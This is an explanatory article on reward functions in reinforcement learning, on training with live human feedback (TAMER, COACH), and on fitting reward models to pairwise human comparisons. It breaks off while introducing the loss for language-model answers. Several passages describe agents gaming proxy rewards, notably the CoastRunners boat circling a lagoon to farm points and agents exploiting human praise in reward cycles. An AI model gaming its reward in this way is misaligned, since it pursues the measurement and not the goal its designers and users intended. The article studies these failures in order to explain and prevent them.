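# Learned reward models and fixed reward functions: how human feedback can update a reward while an agent trains

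## Reward functions supplied by the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The reward defines the task, so the same program in the same surroundings learns to do something else if it is given a different reward. In the older arrangement, a designer writes a rule for the reward before training starts, and a computer applies it at every step. In a newer one, the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that engineers fit to people's judgments of behaviour. Those people can keep judging while the program trains, so the reward can change during training. The newer arrangement uses most of the older one's methods and nearly all its terms.

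### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, such as the image on a game screen, and sends back an *action*, such as a joystick movement. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses the stricter notion of a *state*, a description complete enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. A single screen image is often not a state. In Pong, for example, it does not show which way the ball is moving.

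The *policy* is the function that chooses the agent's actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. In the textbook, it maps each state to a probability for every available action. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, let it depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Some tasks divide naturally into episodes that end, like plays of a game, while others go on without limit.

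The agent's objective is the *return*, a weighted sum of the rewards still to come. Writing $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at time $t$, the discounted return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted sum of rewards stays finite even when a task never ends.

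An exercise in the chapter has an episode of five steps with rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 and a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.5. The return from the start is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. The returns can also be calculated backwards, because each one equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return after it. They are 2, 4, 8, 6 and 2, from the last step to the first. Many learning algorithms use this relation. If $\gamma$ were 0, the return from the start would be −1, and an agent maximising it would avoid the first action whenever an alternative gave a reward of 0. If $\gamma$ were 1, the return would be 12.

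Chance can enter through the policy or through the environment, so the agent maximises the return it can expect on average. The *value function* records this expectation for each state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. This value is a forecast of rewards, so it depends on both the reward function and the policy.

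### What the environment returns

In the standard setup, the environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. This suits reinforcement learning algorithms, which need a great deal of experience to learn. In Mnih and colleagues' *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), a single system learned seven Atari games from the screen, with a training run of ten million frames. The emulator already kept score, so computing the reward from changes in the score took almost no extra work, and no person had to watch the frames and grade the play.

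The environment also supplies a reward at every step, though some of these rewards may be uninformative. For chess, the textbook recommends a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end, so an agent may play dozens of moves before it receives a nonzero reward. The algorithm has to work out which of those moves contributed to the final +1.

The reward function also stays fixed throughout training, so the same state and action always earn the same reward, or the same distribution of rewards. This lets an agent combine evidence from early and late in training. If it follows one policy and averages the returns that follow each visit to a state, the average converges to that state's value as the number of visits grows. If the reward function changed partway through, the average would mix returns from two different tasks.

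"Supplied by the environment" describes where the reward enters the learning algorithm. The chapter counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and sensors. The reward computation is always part of the environment because it defines the agent's task, though the software that performs it may well run on the same machine as the policy.

Even when the environment supplies the reward function, someone has always designed it. The designers of the Atari games decided how many points each event was worth, and they did so for human players. Because scores vary enormously from game to game, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, which let them use the same learning rate across games. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell a large gain from a small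 one. They still evaluated it on the unmodified games, so the quantity the agent learned to maximise differed slightly from the quantity they reported.

In robotics, it is easier to see that people write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses standard simulated robot tasks whose reward functions combine distances, positions and velocities. The textbook suggests giving a pick-and-place arm +1 for each object it places and subtracting a small amount for jerky motion. Someone has to choose the size of that penalty. If it is too small, the arm thrashes about, and if it is too large, the arm may earn the most reward by hardly moving.

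For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. Leike and colleagues point out that games come with a score, but answering emails or running a business does not. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings. In such cases, designers usually settle for a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to correlate with the goal.

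### The boat race

A well-known failure of such a proxy appears in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The post describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct credit for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing quickly and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

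The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. The return contained no term for finishing, so circling in the lagoon was the better policy by the measure used in training. The post describes only one agent in one game and doesn't show how often such behavior occurs.

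DeepMind (2020) described the CoastRunners case as a failure of *reward shaping*, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. This description is a little loose, since the targets were part of the game's own scoring. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the boat's distance along the course, and adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, these rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained going forward. In CoastRunners, the boat gained reward from the targets on every lap without any offsetting loss.

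To fix a reward function, the designer usually watches the agent, works out which part of the function rewarded the unwanted behaviour, changes that part and starts a new training run. For the boat, the change might be to add a bonus for finishing or to reward net progress.

Editing a reward function can easily introduce new errors, as the textbook's maze exercises show. Suppose a robot earns +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Escaping after ten steps brings the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour speed. Giving −1 for every step before the exit corrects this. If the designer later adds 2 to every reward, perhaps to keep the numbers positive, each step inside the maze earns +1 and the best policy is to stay there. In a task that never ends, the same addition would not change the ranking of policies.

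There is a theoretical reason to doubt that editing a reward function will prevent exploits for good. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. If a proxy ranks policies differently from the true goal, and every policy that chooses its actions with some probability is allowed, the pair can be unhackable only if one of the functions is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. This proves that some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true one, but training may not find it. The paper also proves that useful unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies is finite. Still, a designer who has removed the lagoon has removed only the exploit that somebody happened to see, and needed a full training run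 to do it.

OpenAI listed other remedies: learning from demonstrations, carrying over a "common sense" reward from many similar games, and human feedback on the agent's episodes. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles, but they did not report testing this.

### Written or learned, fixed or updated

A person can write a reward function, or a network can learn one from data, and either kind can stay fixed or change. All four combinations occur in practice, but discussions of these remedies often confuse where the function comes from with whether it changes.

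| | Fixed | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| **Written** | The Atari score with rewards cut to +1 and −1, the same from the first frame to the last | A boat-race reward that the designer rewrites after watching the agent circle, before a new run |
| **Learned** | A reward model that engineers fit to human judgments and then freeze while the policy trains on it | The reward model of Christiano and colleagues, which they refitted to new human comparisons while the policy trained |

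A reward function can be updated between training runs or during one. The rewritten boat-race function changes between runs, but within each run it is as fixed as the Atari score, so the learning algorithm never has to handle a change in the reward function. A designer can also alter a written rule during a run, for instance by rewarding easy subtasks early on and removing those rewards later. The reward function then changes while the agent trains, even though no reward model is being learned.

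A frozen reward model has most of the conveniences of the Atari score. It provides a reward automatically at every step with little computation, and the reward for a given input stays the same. It also shares the score's main weakness, which is that people can't correct it once training has started. Learning the reward from people helps with goals that nobody can write down, such as a well-scrambled egg. But people can correct a reward function during training only if it is updated as the agent trains, whether it was written or learned.

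### Fresh and stored experience

How much a change of reward disturbs training depends on which experience the algorithm learns from. An *on-policy* method learns only from behaviour the current policy has just produced. It discards that experience after updating the policy, then collects more.

An *off-policy* method can improve one policy using behaviour from another, such as an earlier version of the same policy or one that explores at random. The agents in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* learned this way. They began by moving entirely at random, reduced the share of random moves to one in ten over the first million frames, and learned from both the random moves and the ones they chose.

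Off-policy methods commonly keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that the algorithm samples from for many later updates. One such buffer held the one million most recent frames. In the Atari experiments of *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), the algorithm made one update for every four new steps, drawing a batch of stored steps each time, so it used each step eight times on average. Each entry records the situation, the action, what followed and the reward the agent received. The recorded reward stays correct if the reward function is fixed, but an update to the function can make it out of date before the algorithm next draws that entry.

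## The cost of asking a person at every step

A person can change a reward during training most directly by watching the agent and rewarding it as it acts. Researchers had built such agents by 2009, and their experiments show how much this requires of the person watching.

### The key press as a reward

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) trained the controller of a simulated artificial arm in this way. The controller took electrical signals recorded earlier from the muscles of an able-bodied person's arm and turned them into speeds for the wrist and elbow joints. A user looked at a picture of the arm with the target position drawn over it, and pressed one key for a reward of +0.5 or another for −0.5. If the user pressed neither key, the reward was 0.

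These numbers went straight into an *actor-critic* algorithm, a standard reinforcement learning method with two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a running estimate $V$ of the value function. After each step the algorithm works out how much better or worse things went than the critic had predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s$ the old state and $s'$ the new one. A positive $\delta$ shifts the policy towards the action it just took, and a negative one shifts it away. Training for 300,000 steps took less than ten minutes of the user's time, and the arm then followed its target angles for most of the test. Some joint angles were consistently a little too high or too low, which Pilarski and colleagues attributed largely to the user's misjudgments about what to reward.

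This design is weak when the user stops pressing keys, because the algorithm treats the silence as a reward of 0 and keeps updating every 5 milliseconds. If the critic has learned to predict approval, $\delta$ turns negative for behaviour that was fine a minute earlier, and the controller explores more widely. That helps when the user wants a new movement, but Pilarski and colleagues warn that prolonged inconsistency can degrade a good policy. They halted learning before the test, but for everyday use they thought it much better to find a way to keep the reward consistent while the user pays less attention.

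People also give praise differently from the way a game awards points. Suppose a trainer praises a robot for every step towards a door and stays silent when it steps back. An agent that adds up its rewards can keep collecting praise by stepping forward and back forever, much as the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which agents often fell into such "positive reward cycles" when researchers treated human feedback as an ordinary reward.

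### A model of the trainer

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already proposed, avoids both problems. The trainer again has one key for approval and one for disapproval. From the presses the agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts the feedback the trainer would give to action $a$ in state $s$, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. In their experiments $\hat{H}$ was a weighted sum of features $\phi(s,a)$ describing the situation and the action. Each press $h$ changed the weights $w$ in proportion to the error in the prediction:

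$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far one press can move the weights. The weights don't change when the trainer doesn't press, because the trainer may be looking elsewhere or may have left satisfied.

A TAMER agent does not add up future feedback either. It uses a discount rate of 0, on the reasoning that an attentive trainer has already thought ahead. For example, a trainer who approves of where a Tetris piece landed has already considered how it affects the rest of the game. The robot at the door would then step forward, because the trainer praises that action.

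Nine people, at least a quarter of whom could not program, trained Tetris agents with TAMER. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. No other method in Knox and Stone's comparison learned nearly as fast, although some eventually cleared far more lines. A genetic algorithm learned nothing for 500 games but reached 586,103 lines a game after 3,000. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. From the sixth game on, most of the agents played with a fixed policy.

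TAMER therefore solved part of the problem. The trainer did not have to respond to every action, because the model could predict feedback for situations the trainer had never seen. The agent also kept what it had learned after the trainer left, but it learned nothing more, because its policy was only the rule "take the action the model rates highest" and the model changed only when the trainer gave feedback. TAMER had no separate policy that could keep practising against the model and find a better way to play.

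The method also needs a trainer who can tell at once whether an action was good. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that TAMER treats each press as a sample of the optimal action-value function, which is the return an agent could expect if it took this action and acted perfectly from then on. This is hard for a trainer to judge when the consequences appear only much later, and Knox and Stone left such tasks to future work. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later version, VI-TAMER, which moved the discount rate close to 1 so that the agent planned for the largest sum of predicted feedback. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, this planning required a model of the environment.

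### Late answers

People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. This delay hardly mattered in Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second. Knox and Stone's second task was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken several more actions by the time a trainer pressed a key.

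Knox and Stone divided the credit from each press among recent steps according to how likely it was that the trainer was responding to each one. For Mountain Car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the credit works out to zero for that step, 25 percent for the step before it, and 37.5 percent for each of the two before that. Up to 75 percent of the signal can therefore go to the wrong actions even when the trainer's judgment is perfect. TAMER agents still did better than a well-tuned reinforcement learning agent over the first five episodes, and about as well afterwards.

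MacGlashan and colleagues assigned each feedback signal to the action six steps earlier, a delay of about 0.2 seconds on a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds. The signal also affected still earlier actions, with less weight the earlier they were. Pilarski and colleagues carried part of each reward forward after the key press, keeping one hundredth of the previous step's reward at each step. Without this, their controller did not settle on an accurate policy.

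### Feedback that depends on the agent's progress

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, which would mean that the feedback the model learns to predict keeps changing, but they did not test this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it with online participants who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. After every step, a participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50.

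The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes it cut through the forbidden cells, took a legal but roundabout route, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode every participant saw the roundabout route. Participants who had watched the dog cut through the forbidden cells gave the first step of this route an average rating of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had already seen the roundabout route twice and −10.8 from those who had seen the best one. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. Participants mildly praised or clearly disapproved of the same action in the same state depending on what they had seen before, and a reward function that depends only on state and action cannot represent that difference.

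MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, so the advantage measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the first, the second has an advantage of about 4 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the third, the second has an advantage of about −5. The dog experiment fits this account only in part. Participants who saw the dog take the roundabout route three times gave the lowest average rating, even though its behaviour had not become worse and the advantage should have been near zero. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

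The team's algorithm, COACH, puts the person in the place of the critic. The signal $f$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Praise makes the action more probable and criticism makes it less so. If the feedback $f$ is 0, the policy doesn't change, so a COACH agent keeps its policy when the trainer leaves. It also stops learning, because it has no model of the trainer to supply feedback.

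One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simplest behaviours but kept forgetting earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer used a burst of rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a correction to its high estimate for staying still, and lowered that estimate below the one for driving forward. COACH instead strengthens a behaviour whenever the trainer praises it.

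In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, asked 50 people to rate agents continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale, for five or ten minutes a game. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed these ratings and found that one person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, especially in two games that required searching a maze. They attribute this to rising expectations, with people rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later wanting it to head for the goal. However, their plots do not show when each rating was given, so lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. To address the inconsistency,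 Ji and Chen compared ratings only within five-second windows, assuming that a person's standard barely changes in that time.

### Hours of attention

All of these training sessions lasted minutes. Christiano and colleagues' Atari runs each lasted 50 million steps, and their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two short clips. The figures below are calculated from their reported numbers, assuming that judging a single step would take as long as comparing two clips.

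| What the person does | Amount | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every step | 50,000,000 judgments | about 42,000 to 69,000 hours |
| Watches every step at normal speed, without judging | 50,000,000 steps at 15 a second | about 930 hours |
| Compares pairs of clips | 5,500 comparisons | about 5 to 8 hours |

Judging every step of one run would take a person 21 to 35 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Christiano and colleagues priced five hours of labelling at about $36, based on the US minimum wage, and a day of computing at about $25. At the same wage, judging every step would cost $300,000 to $500,000.

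The first row overstates what TAMER and COACH need, since their trainers can let many actions pass without comment. The second row is a fairer estimate for COACH, which learns only while someone is there to respond. Even this is too slow, because the computer got through 50 million steps in about a day, nearly 580 a second, and no one can watch a game at almost forty times its normal speed. Christiano and colleagues judged this kind of training infeasible for Atari. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, likewise argue that methods that assume constant feedback are hard to extend to tasks that need a lot of experience.

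Comparisons take little human time because people see only a small part of the run. Each of the 5,500 comparisons involved two clips of 25 steps. Since clips can overlap, the contractors saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55 percent, which agrees with the paper's figure of "less than 1%".

Something else has to supply the reward for the other 99.45 percent. It has to produce a reward at every step, hundreds of times a second, for far less than a person would cost. It also has to score behaviour that nobody has looked at, including behaviour the agent has just discovered. The policy must be able to keep improving from these rewards when no one is present, which TAMER's could not do. Zhang and colleagues built a small substitute of this kind. While each person rated the agent, a second network learned to predict the ratings, and it then replaced the person for another ten minutes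 of training. This network had a score from its trainer for nearly every moment it learned from. Christiano and colleagues' contractors said only which of two clips was better, so the reward for each step had to come from those comparisons.

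## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

Contractors for Christiano and colleagues watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which "better things happen". They could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. The reward model had to learn the whole task from a few hundred to a few thousand of these answers.

A database stored each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$. The clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are sequences of observations and actions, without rewards. The label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the person couldn't compare the clips, the program discarded the pair.

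### From a label to a loss

The reward model $\hat r(o,a)$ outputs one number for each step. Adding these numbers over a clip gives a predicted total, $S_1$ for the first clip and $S_2$ for the second. A formula then turns the two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. The probability is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as the first total increases relative to the second. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the formula follows if a person perceives each total with a random error from a Gumbel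 distribution and picks whichever seems larger, while other error distributions give other models.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the two entries of the label. Each stored comparison then has a cross-entropy loss $\ell$, and training minimises the sum of these losses over the database:

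$$\ell = -\mu_1 \log p - \mu_2 \log(1-p)$$

Suppose the model predicts total rewards of 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 0.731. The table shows the loss for each possible answer and the resulting push on each total, which is the negative gradient of the loss before the learning rate scales it.

| The person's answer | Loss | Push on the first total (2.0) | Push on the second total (1.0) |
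|---|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.313 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Second clip is better | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | −0.231 | +0.231 |

An answer that agrees with the prediction slightly widens the gap between the totals. An answer that contradicts it narrows the gap almost three times as strongly, and a tie also narrows it.

Under the formula, a mistake is nearly impossible once the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The correction matters more when the totals are far apart. With a gap of 10, an answer that contradicts the prediction would produce a loss of 10 under the plain formula, and the gradient on the totals would be close to its maximum. With the correction,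 the loss is about 3 and the gradient is almost zero, so a single slip has little effect on the reward model.

### From a clip to its steps

The agent needs a reward at every step, but each label covers a whole clip, so training uses the sum of the predicted rewards for the steps in the clip. A label that pushes this sum up pushes each step's reward up by the same amount. It therefore takes many labels to single out the steps that matter. In Pong, the ball crosses the middle of the screen in both good and bad clips, so the upward and downward pushes on those steps roughly cancel. The ball gets past the opponent's paddle mostly in clips that people prefer, so the predicted reward for those steps rises.

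The reward also rises for moments that tend to come shortly before a success, because they often share a clip with it. This may help the agent. In the simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance on the way to success. For the same reason, the reward can also rise for things that only coincide with success. Tien and colleagues (2023), cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, found that models trained on comparisons are prone to attribute reward to irrelevant features, since each label carries so little information.

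Taking the sum also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this with an example of two cars near a brick wall. One car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it when the clip ends, so its total is 0. The other avoids a crash but gets scraped, and loses some reward for it. The sum favours the first car, though most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, the amount by which a clip's actions fall short of the best available ones. In a grid-world task, regret predicted real people's choices better than the sum did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, computing regret requires the values of an optimal policy, which are unknown at the start of training.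 Christiano and colleagues reduced the mismatch differently, by instructing contractors to judge only events they could see in the clip.

### Scoring clips that nobody has seen

Fitting the labels changes the parameters of a network, which outputs a number for any input of the right form. For Atari, the input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. An image of the ball behind the opponent's paddle gets a high reward if it resembles the images in clips that people preferred, even if no one has seen that exact rally. The reward model can therefore supply rewards in place of the person on the 99 percent of steps that no one watches. Christiano and colleagues covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle so that the network could not get the reward directly from the display.

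The labels constrain the reward model's total predicted reward only for clips that people have judged. For behaviour unlike anything in those clips, the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates, and there is no label to correct it if it is wrong. A policy trained to maximise predicted reward may then learn behaviour that the model scores too highly.

The reward model often generalised well enough for agents to learn from it. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as *synthetic* labels, which a computer produced by picking the clip with the higher true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved substantially in most of them, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game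 are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent beat the one trained on the score because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the differences between games may be partly luck.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on both expert demonstrations and comparisons, then plotted the learned reward against the game's own reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Models fitted to synthetic labels followed the true reward reasonably well in most games, but models fitted to people's labels varied more. In Q\*bert, the human-trained model could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two over a short stretch, but this mattered little over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human-trained model failed, partly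 because people penalised the character's death and the game's score does not. Whether this is an error in the reward model is debatable, since the people may have wanted something different from what the game's designers rewarded.

### Comparisons or scores

A person could instead score each clip. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially in the robot tasks and for new behaviours such as a backflip. A score requires a standard, and in the virtual dog experiment the participants' standard depended on what the dog had done before. This may explain why comparisons were easier, since the other clip provides the standard.

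A comparison between two clips carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour this way.

Christiano and colleagues tested how using comparisons affects learning by training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks. The researchers think this is probably because the size of the rewards varies a great deal in those tasks, which makes exact totals hard to predict. In Atari, where they had clipped the rewards to +1 and −1, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

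A computer generated the scores in this test, and they were perfectly consistent. Comparisons still worked better in the robot results, which is quite strong evidence that they make the fitting problem easier. These results don't show how consistent people are, and the paper's only evidence on that is the team's own experience.

The team also tested single frames against clips in the robot tasks, and found that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team aimed for the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun.

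### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 3 to the reward model's output at every step raises the total of each 25-step clip in a comparison by 75. The difference between the two totals stays the same, so the predicted probability and the loss do too. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine this constant.

In some tasks, the constant added to each step's reward affects which behaviour is best. The robot in the textbook's maze, for example, should get −1 for each step before the exit. Any two equally long clips from inside the maze have the same total, so a perfect judge would call every pair a tie. A model that gives +1 per step fits those ties equally well, but a robot trained on it would learn to stay inside. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on totals may fail to identify a suitable reward function in tasks like this, where episodes starting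 from the same state can differ in length. One remedy is to add pairs of clips that supply the missing information, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) did with 50 computer-labelled pairs per dataset.

Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. This also made it harmless to add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, the constant raises every policy's return by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$. With the discount rate of 0.99 from their Atari runs, an extra 3 per step adds 300.

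In principle, the labels contain information about the reward's scale, since doubling the totals in the worked example to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the reward scale-free on the grounds that preferences depend only on differences, but this argument shows only that adding a constant makes no difference. The scale is uncertain because nobody knows how reliable the person is. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ that multiplies the totals in the formula. A person with $\beta = 2$ judging totals of 2.0 and 1.0 has the same choice probabilities as a person with $\beta = 1$ judging 4.0 and 2.0. The usual formula sets $\beta$ to 1, so the learned scale partly reflects how reliable the labellers were.

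Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the size of the training updates, and Ibarz and colleagues found deep reinforcement learning very sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Both teams therefore *normalised* the reward model's output, shifting it to an average of zero and rescaling it to a fixed standard deviation. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also settled on 0.05, by experiment, and recalculated the normalisation every 100,000 steps. Normalisation stabilises training but cannot recover the missing constant. In the maze, where every step should earn −1, shifting the average to zero would remove the penalty for taking longer.

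Several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. This problem is called *partial identifiability*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown about the reward function for several kinds of comparison.

| Comparisons available | What remains undetermined |
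|---|---|
| With Bradley-Terry errors, between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards of transitions that can never happen |
| With Bradley-Terry errors, between whole trajectories from a starting state | Rewards of unreachable transitions, and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Without errors, between stretches of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions and at least the scale; in some environments more, but never the order of the rewards or which are zero |

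The constant does not appear in the first row because that case allows comparisons between stretches of different lengths, even between one step and an empty stretch. A person who prefers the empty stretch shows that the step's reward is negative. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of length limits to future work, so the first row does not apply to pairs of 25-step clips.

The last row shows that a judge who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who sometimes does. Mistakes are more common when two clips are close in value, so their frequency shows how close the clips are, while perfect answers show only the order. Suppose a perfect judge ranks outcome C above B and B above A. Values of 3 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A fit this ranking, but so do 1.5, 1 and 0. If the agent can choose either B for certain or an even chance of A or C, the gamble is worth 1.5 under the first set of values,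 which is more than B, and 0.75 under the second, which is less.

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of ambiguity in a learned reward do no harm if the agent only has to find an optimal policy in the environment where it learned the reward. The ambiguity left by error-free comparisons is an exception. These results assume unlimited data and people whose errors follow the formula exactly, so the uncertainty is bound to be larger with a few thousand labels from real contractors.

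### Guarding against overfitting

A neural network can fit a few thousand labels largely by memorising them. To detect this, Christiano and colleagues held out $1/e$ of the labels, about 37 percent, and measured the loss on those as well. They also penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Christiano and colleagues usually trained an ensemble of three networks, each on its own random sample of the labels, and averaged their outputs. The networks' outputs can differ by an added constant and in scale, so the team normalised each network's outputs before averaging. The team also used disagreement among the networks to help choose which clips to show people. Ibarz and colleagues did not use an ensemble because it slowed updates to the reward model, and using it to choose clips worked no better than choosing them at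 random. They relied instead on weight penalties and on noise added to the input images.

### One score for a whole answer

For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

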